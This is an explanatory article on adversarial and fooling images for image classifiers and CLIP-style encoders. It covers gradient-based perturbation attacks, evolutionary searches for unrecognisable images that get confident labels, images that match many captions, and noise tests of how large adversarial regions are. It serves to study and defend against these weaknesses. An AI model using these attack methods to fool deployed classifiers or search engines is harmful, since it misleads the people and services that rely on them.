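# Generating and mapping adversarial images beyond small perturbations

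## Adversarial images and the regions they form

An adversarial image is one that an image classifier mislabels even though people can easily see what it shows. The classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence for each label. All the images it accepts have the same size, so each is a point in an *image space* with one dimension per pixel value. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (frogs, ships, trucks and so on), has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 dimensions. Networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, have much larger image spaces. For example, OverFeat, which Tabacof and Valle (2015) studied in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, takes 146,523 values.

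Pixel values run from a minimum to a maximum, commonly scaled to 0 and 1, so the space of possible images is a box. The classifier assigns a label to every point in the box, and these labels divide it into regions separated by *decision boundaries*. Tabacof and Valle draw this as a two-colour map, with banana on one side and mushroom on the other. An attack moves a banana photograph a short distance across the boundary, to an image that people still see as a banana. An *adversarial region* is a set of neighbouring images, all of which the classifier gets wrong. With 256 levels per value, the CIFAR-10 box holds about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. Nearly all of them look like television static, which the classifier still labels, and only a tiny fraction are photographs.

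Most research on adversarial images examines how close the nearest misclassified image is to a given photograph. A smaller body of work studies misclassified images as a set, including how many there are and how far they extend from any photograph.

### The smallest change that alters a label

The usual attack goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from a correctly classified image x and looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return a chosen wrong label l:

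minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps the result inside the box. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixel values change. Tabacof and Valle showed that the problem is non-convex even when the classifier is linear, so in practice attacks find approximate solutions.

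Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), that moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss on the true label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard attack. This method repeats smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back to the nearest point of the permitted set after each one.

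A very small change to an image can make a network mislabel it. In the 2013 experiments, the ImageNet network AlexNet labelled altered photographs of all sorts "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small effects. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size w, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εwn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

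All three algorithms need gradients, so they require *white-box* access, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), adds a grey-box case for partial knowledge. A black-box attacker can make an adversarial image using a substitute classifier of his own, then send it to the real target. This relies on *transfer*, which occurs when an image made to fool one classifier also fools another. Transfer was uneven even in the earliest results. In one of the comparisons by Szegedy and colleagues, images that always fooled one small digit-reading network fooled a second, wider network 6.6% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled the second network.

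*Adversarial training* means training a classifier on the worst images an attack can find at each stage. Mądry and colleagues express this as finding the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss any permitted change can cause. A *certified defence* supplies a proof that no change within a stated distance alters a given image's label. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defines this property as ε-local robustness. Progress by training has been slow. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks its makers tried. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% with far more computation, while ordinary accuracy on the task is close to 100%.

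### Two definitions

The "permitted set" in most of this work is a *norm ball*, all images within a distance ε of a given one. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, ℓ∞ takes the largest change to any single value, and ℓ0 counts the values that change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, set ε, the budget, at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These budgets are still widely used. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, drew on 98 robust CIFAR-10 models ranked under the ℓ∞ budget and 20 under the ℓ2 budget. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow rather different changes. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, over three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by half its range.

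Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the definitions that separate attacks inside the ball from the rest. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let the *oracle* o give the true label of any image in O; in practice the oracle is human judgement. Let f be the classifier and T a set of test images. The *perturbation-based adversarial images* are

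Aₚ = { x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

In words, x lies within ε of a test image that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. The *unrestricted adversarial images* are

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Aₚ is a subset of Aᵤ, because any x in Aₚ belongs to O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all that Aᵤ requires. In practice, Aᵤ also contains images that are not in Aₚ. If the classifier misclassifies a newly made stop sign in an odd typeface, far from every test photograph, that image belongs to Aᵤ but not Aₚ. The same is usually true of an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker involved. Static belongs to neither set, because people have no label for it. Goodfellow and colleagues put such inputs in a "rubbish class", and confidently labeling one of them "frog" is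 a different kind of error.

If a changed image stays inside the ball, it is assumed to keep the original's label, so nobody has to look at it. Outside the ball, researchers have to measure *label validity* (whether people still assign the image to the class its maker intended), which is why Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge the images their generative network produced. The original label can also be wrong inside the ball, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit it.

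### Distance and what people see

Adding 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph makes it slightly brighter but changes nothing that a person would call its content. Yet the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is √(3072 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.5, about eleven times the budget of 0.5. (Values already above 0.9 stop at 1, so the distance is a little smaller for bright pictures.) The ℓ∞ distance is more than three times the ℓ∞ budget.

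Like a change in brightness, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel or rotating it slightly barely changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large move in any of these norms. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that deleting a few important edges can alter what people see while moving the image only a small distance. Closeness in the norm is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for looking alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts it. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for better notions of perceptual similarity. One candidate, adopted in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), is LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. It tracks human judgements better than the norms do, but it is circular, because it relies on the kind of network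 whose failures it is meant to measure.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used security considerations to argue against restricting attacks to a small ball around an image. They classified attackers by what they are free to submit, ranging from those who must return an indistinguishable copy of an image they did not choose to those who may submit anything. In between, an attacker may have to preserve the content of a given image, avoid suspicion, or deliver a payload such as the advertisement in a spam picture. The group looked for a real product or service whose attacker had to stay indistinguishable and found no compelling example. A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it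 over.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defended classifier, which Mądry and colleagues had built for the MNIST handwritten digits. At the time, it had withstood every attack within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues went outside that ball by altering only background pixels, which left the digits perfectly legible, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. Gilmer's colleagues on the paper included Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, and they write that the ball was meant as a toy problem whose solution might generalise.

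The ball is still useful because it is exact, which lets two laboratories attack the same classifier under the same budget and compare results. It also allows proofs. Croce and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy within the ball and certificates give a lower bound. Nobody can write down a comparable set for "everything people would call a cat". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that a classifier which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This assumes the attacker can make the small change, which is doubtful for someone painting a road sign but true for anyone who uploads a file. On this view, robustness within the ball is necessary but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues share this view in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), but observe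 that classifiers still largely fail this test after a decade and that most research has considered only changes within the ball.

The newest evidence suggests that robustness to small perturbations carries over poorly to images beyond that range. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and used a generative network to make images on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images. Each classifier matched a participant's choice 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Rates near 50% are partly a result of the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person on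 each image, but none of the four matched people clearly more often than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### What one can ask of a region

Early papers disagreed about how adversarial images are distributed. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a photograph would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and found wrong labels over long, continuous stretches. They concluded that adversarial images fill broad subspaces instead of being scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. Tabacof and Valle pointed out that isolated points would be much less worrying in practice than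 large, compact regions, because only a guided search with full access to the model could reach such points.

"Large" and "compact" cover several properties, each of which calls for its own measurement:

- Is the region stable under noise? One adds random changes to an adversarial image and counts how often the wrong label survives.
- How many dimensions has it? One can count the mutually perpendicular directions that each lead from a photograph to a misclassification, or estimate the dimension of everything that receives a given label.
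- What share of its surroundings does it fill? This is the chance that a random point nearby has a wrong label.
- Is it connected, so that a path runs from one adversarial image to another without crossing correctly labelled ground?
- Do its images look real, or does most of it consist of pictures that no one could name?

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Volume is especially misleading in many dimensions. Shrinking a 3,072-dimensional box by 1% along every side leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so random sampling can miss a region that reaches almost as far as its surroundings in every direction. Errors can also be easy to find when they occupy a tiny share of the volume. Goodfellow remarks in the 2018 paper that the images produced by the fast gradient sign method have no volume, yet fool most undefended networks with very high probability.

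In an early study, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent repeatedly from random starting points inside the ball around a single image, up to 100,000 times for some images. The runs ended at many separate peaks of the loss. These peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the set of adversarial images has many dimensions and may be connected, though a high loss along the line does not prove that the model mislabels every image on it.

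The answers also depend on the space searched. A search over pixels can reach every possible image, including static. A search over *latent codes* varies the numbers from which a generative model makes an image. Reznik and colleagues adjusted 130 such numbers to control images with 49,152 pixel values. The results mostly look like pictures of something, but a smooth generator with 130 inputs can produce a set of images with at most 130 dimensions, so a region mapped this way is a thin slice of the one in pixel space. A search over transformation parameters is even narrower. Rotating a photograph and shifting it in two directions takes three numbers, and small values of all three preserve its content while moving it well outside the usual norm ball.

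## Evolving unrecognisable images that classifiers label with confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random noise or simple patterns instead of photographs, and used artificial evolution to change them until a network assigned them to a class with high confidence. Most of the resulting images look like television static or abstract wallpaper, but AlexNet labelled many of them starfish, baseball or remote control with over 99% confidence.

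Nguyen and colleagues called these *fooling images*. Like static, they are not strictly adversarial images, because people have no label for them that the classifier could contradict. The classifier's mistake is being too confident. If a network must divide 100% confidence among a thousand classes, the best it can do on static is give each class about 0.1%.

### One champion for every class

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies, and retains whatever scores best. With a single score, such as confidence in "starfish", the population tends to converge on one image or a few near-copies, and covering ImageNet would take a thousand separate searches. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". Their archive has one slot per class, which holds the best image found so far for that class.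 Each step of the loop works as follows:

1. Pick an image at random from the archive.
2. Copy it and alter the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the classifier, which returns a confidence for every class.
4. Put the copy into every slot whose champion it beats.

One run can yield up to a thousand different images, because a better starfish image never replaces the best baseball image. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general algorithm, which assigns each candidate to one slot according to its measured features, such as a robot's height and weight. In the classifier version, one image can hold several slots at once.

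Mouret and Clune also argue that a shared search finds better champions than separate searches would, because an image evolved for one class may be a good starting point for another, which they call "goal switching". For fooling images, the shared search mainly saved computing time. Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time.

### Pixel values and pattern-producing networks

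The images that evolution can find depend on how the program stores them. In the *direct encoding*, the program stores a list of pixel values, 784 for a handwritten digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet image. Each value starts out random and initially has a 10% chance of changing whenever the program copies the image. This chance halves every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the images keep looking like static.

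The *indirect encoding* stores each image as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns its colour. Running the network over all coordinates produces the whole image. Each node computes a sine, Gaussian, sigmoid or linear function. A Gaussian of x is symmetric about the centre, so it makes the left half of the image mirror the right, while a sine of y repeats a motif down the image. Evolution starts with no hidden nodes and adds them over time, while also changing the weights, functions and wiring. Because the same network colours every pixel, a single mutation can alter the whole image in a regular way.

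CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used them to evolve pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name its creator had given it. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own runs would also produce recognisable images.

### Confidence reached

On LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the thousand classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on photographs it classifies correctly.

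Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches and extended them to ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also added a much simpler search. It starts from a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel, replaces it with a random number, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. Their median confidences were:

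| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, 2014 budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Pixel values, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, 2014 budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| One value at a time, from black | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

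Static can fool ImageNet networks more effectively than the 2014 results suggested. About six times as many queries brought AlexNet's median confidence close to 100%. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static, and ResNet-50 was the hardest.

The one-value search changed only 1.25 to 3.62% of the values, leaving a black picture with scattered coloured dots. It has no archive, so sharing between classes is evidently not necessary for finding fooling images. However, this result doesn't isolate the archive's contribution, because starting from black also helps, since the same search did worst when it started from random noise. Some classes were also resistant, which the medians don't show. The one-value search averaged 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, against 99% on the transformer.

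### Differences between classes, runs and networks

In 2014, CPPN images were least successful for dogs and cats, which make up a large block of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network may have overfitted these classes less because it was trained on many more pictures of them than of most things. Alternatively, evolution may have struggled to find an image that scores high for a Japanese spaniel without also scoring high for a Blenheim spaniel, since the two compete for the same total confidence. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, each breed could score low even when the combined score for all dog breeds is close to 100%, and the apparent resistance would be partly an artefact of the class list.

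Within one run, champions of related classes often look alike because they descend from the same ancestor. One pattern served for three kinds of lizard and another for three kinds of toy dog. A fresh run found different patterns for the same classes. The region that AlexNet assigns to a class therefore contains several quite dissimilar sorts of image, though nobody in this work tested whether a path within the region joins them. (Later researchers measured the diversity of attacks formally; Nguyen and colleagues judged it by eye.)

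Many CPPN images contain some feature of their target. The baseball image has red stitching on white, and the starfish image has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated motif, confidence in many images fell a little. AlexNet seems to add up local evidence whether or not the parts form an object.

Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for about 20%. A random guess would match one time in a thousand, so the networks share some of the features that evolution exploits, though the extreme confidence is more specific to the network under attack.

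### What people see in them

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) first tested the claim that these images are "totally unrecognizable", by showing 48 of the CPPN images to 200 people. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random alternative, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict.

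That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results and found that the average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. A few pictures accounted for much of this agreement. The "chain-link fence", for example, plainly looks like a chain-link fence, so AlexNet labelled it correctly and it isn't a fooling image.

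For most of the others, people seem to have used colour or shape to rule out bad options. Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing alternatives that shared the picture's obvious features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for an orange curve labelled "volcano". Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while AlexNet had chosen its label from 1,000 options with over 99% confidence. People did no better than chance on the static generated to be classified as MNIST digits. All these participants had to choose a label, so even the higher figures measure resemblance and don't show whether anyone would have called the picture a volcano unprompted.

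### Training against fooling images

Adding a class for fooling images and retraining did not stop evolution from fooling LeNet. Nguyen and colleagues evolved new CPPN images against the retrained network, added them to the class, and trained again, repeating the process through fifteen networks. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%.

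Training a new AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the fooling class. It had learned what CPPN pictures look like, which helps against this one encoding but is little evidence that it would resist static or dots.

The 2025 retraining was less successful, and the CPPN search still reached 83.97% on AlexNet. But it was a weaker defence than the one from 2014, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer and left unchanged the features that the earlier confidence depended on. Their one-value search, with its budget tripled to 150,000 queries, reached medians of 97% or more on all three retrained networks. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against evolved pixel values, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%.

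Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network to have low confidence on noise images by penalising its highest class confidence on each. The network still gave high confidence to some images close to the noise, so they then penalised the image with the highest confidence within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. Their test attacks kept to the same radius of 0.3, whereas an evolutionary search can reach any image within the allowed pixel range.

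### Why the confidence is so high

Nguyen and colleagues attributed the confident labels to the use of *discriminative* models. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and needs only boundaries that separate the classes. The region it labels "starfish" may be enormous, with starfish photographs occupying only a small part of it, so an image deep inside the region can get a high score without resembling those photographs. A *generative* model also learns p(x), the probability of the image itself, and could lower its confidence in a label when the image is improbable.

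Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear explanation of small perturbations to these unrecognisable images, arguing that a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. If so, finding such images should require no search, so they tested an MNIST network on random Gaussian noise. The network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the samples. However, about two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the 0-to-1 range of MNIST pixels, so the samples are not valid images.

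Hein and colleagues proved a version of this argument for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, t). Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and is exactly linear on each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, then beyond some point αx stays within one piece, where the score of class k is α(Vₖ·x) + aₖ, with Vₖ and aₖ fixed. The gap between the top class's score and any other then grows in proportion to α, and the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided no two classes have identical V in that piece. But pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out, so the theorem explains a tendency of these networks without proving that fooling images exist within those bounds.

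This matters for choosing between explanations, because the same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function networks. Their scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from each training image, so far from the data every class gets nearly equal confidence. Such a network can be just as discriminative as AlexNet, so discriminative training alone does not cause the confident labels, and the form of the function matters too.

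There is also evidence against the linear account, at least for small perturbations. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) presents two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. Generative models have not proved a dependable guard either, since Hein and colleagues cite findings that they can assign high probability to images unlike anything in their training data. Clune told the magazine Nautilus that he knew of nobody with "a very good handle" on the cause. The most defensible reading is that training constrains a network only near its data, and that the network's functional form determines how it behaves elsewhere.

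### Images that match many captions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It turns images and texts into vectors and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between them, with well-matched pairs scoring only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reversed the aim of MAP-Elites and looked for one image that fits many captions. For a set of captions C and a score s(x, c), they minimised

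L(x) = −min over c ∈ C of s(x, c)

This always works on the caption that currently fits worst, so the image cannot succeed by matching a few captions very well.

The images were made in three ways: gradient descent from noise, an evolutionary search over the latent codes of an image generator, and projected gradient descent from an existing picture. The last method keeps the picture recognisable, so its results contradict a true label and are adversarial images in the strict sense. For the titles of ten famous paintings, the image made from noise scored about 0.54 on every title, while the paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 on their own titles. Another image, made for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes and 87.3% of those in the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted.

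Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the *modality gap*: CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate areas, so an unnatural image can lie closer to the texts than any photograph does. Shifting the two groups towards each other cut the figure from 99.92% to 3.2%. New images made against the shifted model raised it back to 63.2%, so the gap is probably only part of the cause.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in *SPOOK*, where they applied the one-value search to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. Starting from white, they changed about 0.3% of the values for OpenCLIP and 0.6% for DINOv3. Given the nearly blank images that resulted, OpenCLIP ranked the intended target first among a thousand for 94.1% of targets, and DINOv3 did so for 85.8%. Images with the same number of random dots did no better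 than chance. DINOv3 has no text vectors, so a gap between text and images cannot explain its failures.

Mild compression or cropping ruins most of these images, and those made for one OpenCLIP model matched their target on another only 1.1% of the time. But a search engine with a known, fixed encoder is still vulnerable to anyone who can upload a file unaltered. When the group gradually blended a dotted image into a real photograph of its target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the photograph. In those cases, the dotted image and the photograph lie in separate regions of high similarity, at least along the straight line between them.

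## Adding random noise to adversarial images to test how isolated they are

To test whether adversarial images are isolated points, Tabacof and Valle added random noise to images that fooled three classifiers. Many of the images kept their wrong labels under noise stronger than the change that had created them. Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial images occupy large regions of pixel space. The result rules out isolated points, but in a space with many thousands of dimensions, an image can keep its wrong label under strong noise even if the region it lies in is very thin.

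### Finding a small distortion

Let X be an image with correct label c, let D be a distortion, and let p = f(X + D) be the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the distorted image. Pixel values run from L to U. Tabacof and Valle started from a version of the smallest-change problem that accepts any wrong label:

minimise ‖D‖ subject to L ≤ X + D ≤ U and maxᵢ(pᵢ − p_c) > 0

The last condition, that some label scores higher than the correct one, makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between any two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a downhill search cannot get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. A linear classifier with several classes gives label c to every image inside a flat-sided region, and the attacker needs an image outside it. If two distortions move the image out through opposite sides, their midpoint can leave it inside. A search may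 therefore find one distortion that works and miss a smaller one.

Tabacof and Valle simplified the problem much as Szegedy and colleagues had, by choosing a wrong label a in advance and replacing the condition with a penalty:

minimise ‖D‖ + C·H(p, pᴬ) subject to L ≤ X + D ≤ U

Here pᴬ puts all the probability on label a, and H is the cross-entropy, which equals −log pₐ and shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in a. For a fixed C, this version is convex for logistic regression, but not for a network with hidden layers. An arbitrary wrong label may need a larger distortion than the nearest wrong label, but trying all thousand ImageNet labels for every photograph would have taken too long.

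They solved the new problem with L-BFGS-B, a form of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within set limits. The search has one variable per pixel value, far fewer than a large network has weights, so a method that estimates curvature is computationally practical.

The weight C sets the balance between the two terms. If C is too small, the distortion stays short but the image never reaches label a. If C is too large, the image reaches label a with a needlessly long distortion. Tabacof and Valle looked for the smallest C that works, using a bisection search:

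1. Start with a tiny C and double it until L-BFGS-B finds an image that the classifier labels a.
2. Take this C as the upper limit and 0 as the lower limit.
3. Try the midpoint, starting from the previous distortion. If it succeeds, keep the new distortion and make the midpoint the upper limit. If it fails, make it the lower limit.
4. Repeat until the limits almost meet, then return the last successful distortion.

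This procedure pushes the image back towards the decision boundary, so the final image should be only slightly on the wrong side.

### The noise test

The three classifiers were logistic regression on MNIST (about 7.5% error), a convolutional network on MNIST (0.8% error), and OverFeat on ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For OverFeat, they took five photographs from each of five classes, such as banana and volcano, and used five wrong labels as targets for each photograph. For each MNIST classifier, they took 125 digits and used one randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each digit.

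They then added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each adversarial image and its original, with 100 random draws at each noise level. The noise had the same mean as the values of the distortion D, and its variance was λ times theirs, with λ ranging from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵. At λ = 2⁵, the noise had 32 times the variance of the distortion, or about 5.7 times its standard deviation.

Changing the labels of all the adversarial images took noise with a much higher variance than the distortion, especially for OverFeat. The original images were even more stable. Stability varied a great deal between individual images. For almost every image tested on OverFeat, the 100 noisy copies either all kept the label or all lost it. On MNIST, the proportion that kept the label varied much more smoothly from image to image.

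Adversarial distortions contain more extreme values than Gaussian noise. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, averaged 6.5 for OverFeat and 17.6 for the convolutional MNIST network. Tabacof and Valle therefore ran a second test at λ = 1, in which they drew each pixel's noise at random from the distribution of values in D, preserving the extreme values but scrambling their positions. On OverFeat, this heavy-tailed noise changed the classification of more images than Gaussian noise did, both adversarial and original, but it made little difference on MNIST.

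### What a flat boundary would predict

To judge how much we can infer from these results about the size of a region, suppose that the boundary near an adversarial image is flat and that the noise has zero mean. Noise with the same variance as D then has about the same length as D. But only movement perpendicular to the boundary can bring the image back to the correct side. The noise spreads evenly over all n dimensions, so its standard deviation in that direction is only ‖D‖/√n. OverFeat has 146,523 inputs and √146,523 ≈ 383, so noise as long as D typically moves the image perpendicular to the boundary by only about ‖D‖/383.

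Now suppose the image is past the boundary by 1% of ‖D‖, which is 3.83 of these standard deviations. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the chance that a noisy copy returns to the correct side is

Φ(−0.01 × 383) = Φ(−3.83) ≈ 0.00006

With 32 times the variance, the standard deviation is 5.66 times as large, and the chance that the noise removes the wrong label is Φ(−0.68) ≈ 0.25. An image that is almost on the boundary would keep its wrong label about three times out of four, even under the strongest noise in the experiment.

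An image can keep its wrong label under noise even if the region with that label is thin. Suppose the image is in the middle of a layer whose thickness is 2% of ‖D‖, the distance the attack had to cover. Noise as long as D would push only about one noisy copy in 8,000 out of the layer. Surviving noise therefore rules out an isolated point, but not a thin layer.

The number of dimensions could also explain much of the difference between the datasets. MNIST has 784 inputs, and √784 = 28, so for noise as long as D, an image past the boundary by 1% of ‖D‖ lies only 0.28 of the noise's standard deviations beyond it. That noise would push 39% of copies back across the boundary, compared with 0.006% for OverFeat. The MNIST images would therefore look much less stable even if their regions had the same shape, relative to the distortion, as OverFeat's.

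Assuming zero-mean noise is a simplification, because the actual noise had the same mean as D. If D slightly brightens the whole picture, every noisy copy is brighter too. With a flat boundary perpendicular to D, this pushes the copies further onto the wrong side, so they are more likely to survive. The effect is probably small for OverFeat. Tabacof and Valle list a mean of 118.4 on the 0-to-255 scale for OverFeat's distortions, but a shift that large would be obvious in the pictures, which look unchanged. The 118.4 presumably includes the average pixel value of the training images, which they subtract before feeding images to the network.

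The flatness assumption is harder to defend. Zero-mean noise can carry at most half of the copies across a flat boundary, yet some OverFeat images lost their label in all 100 draws. A slight curve would explain this. Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius 50‖D‖ and the image is 1% of ‖D‖ inside its surface. In many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the image to the centre, and its length barely varies. By Pythagoras' theorem, every draw then moves the image away from the centre by nearly the same amount. Noise with half the variance of D pushes 0.3% of copies out of the ball, and noise with twice the variance pushes out 99.7%. So an image in a region far larger than D can fail the noise test, while one in a thin flat layer passes it.

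Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested much stronger noise on CLIP. Their attack changed each pixel value by up to 4/255. Random noise of the same size left the images adversarial, but noise of 48/255 restored the right label to many of them. They also measured how far noise moved each image's vector inside the network. Weak noise moved the vectors of adversarial images slightly less than those of ordinary images, while strong noise moved them much more. This difference can be used to detect attacks. The attack raises the loss as much as it can within the 4/255 limit, rather than finding the smallest distortion that changes the label, so its images may start deeper in the adversarial region than Tabacof and Valle's.

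### Random noise and worst-case changes

The factor of √n also explains why the original photographs are so stable when adversarial images are so close to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked this out for cases between purely random noise and a full attack. They picked a random subspace S with m of the d dimensions of image space, and looked for the shortest change r_S within S that alters the label. If r* is the shortest change in any direction, then for a linear classifier

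‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

with high probability when m is large. The reason is that a random m-dimensional subspace contains only about √(m/d) of the length of the boundary's normal, so the image must travel further by the inverse of that factor. When m = 1, the change follows a single random direction and has to be of the order of √d times as long as the worst-case change. When m is 1% of d, it needs to be only ten times as long, and may still be too faint to see.

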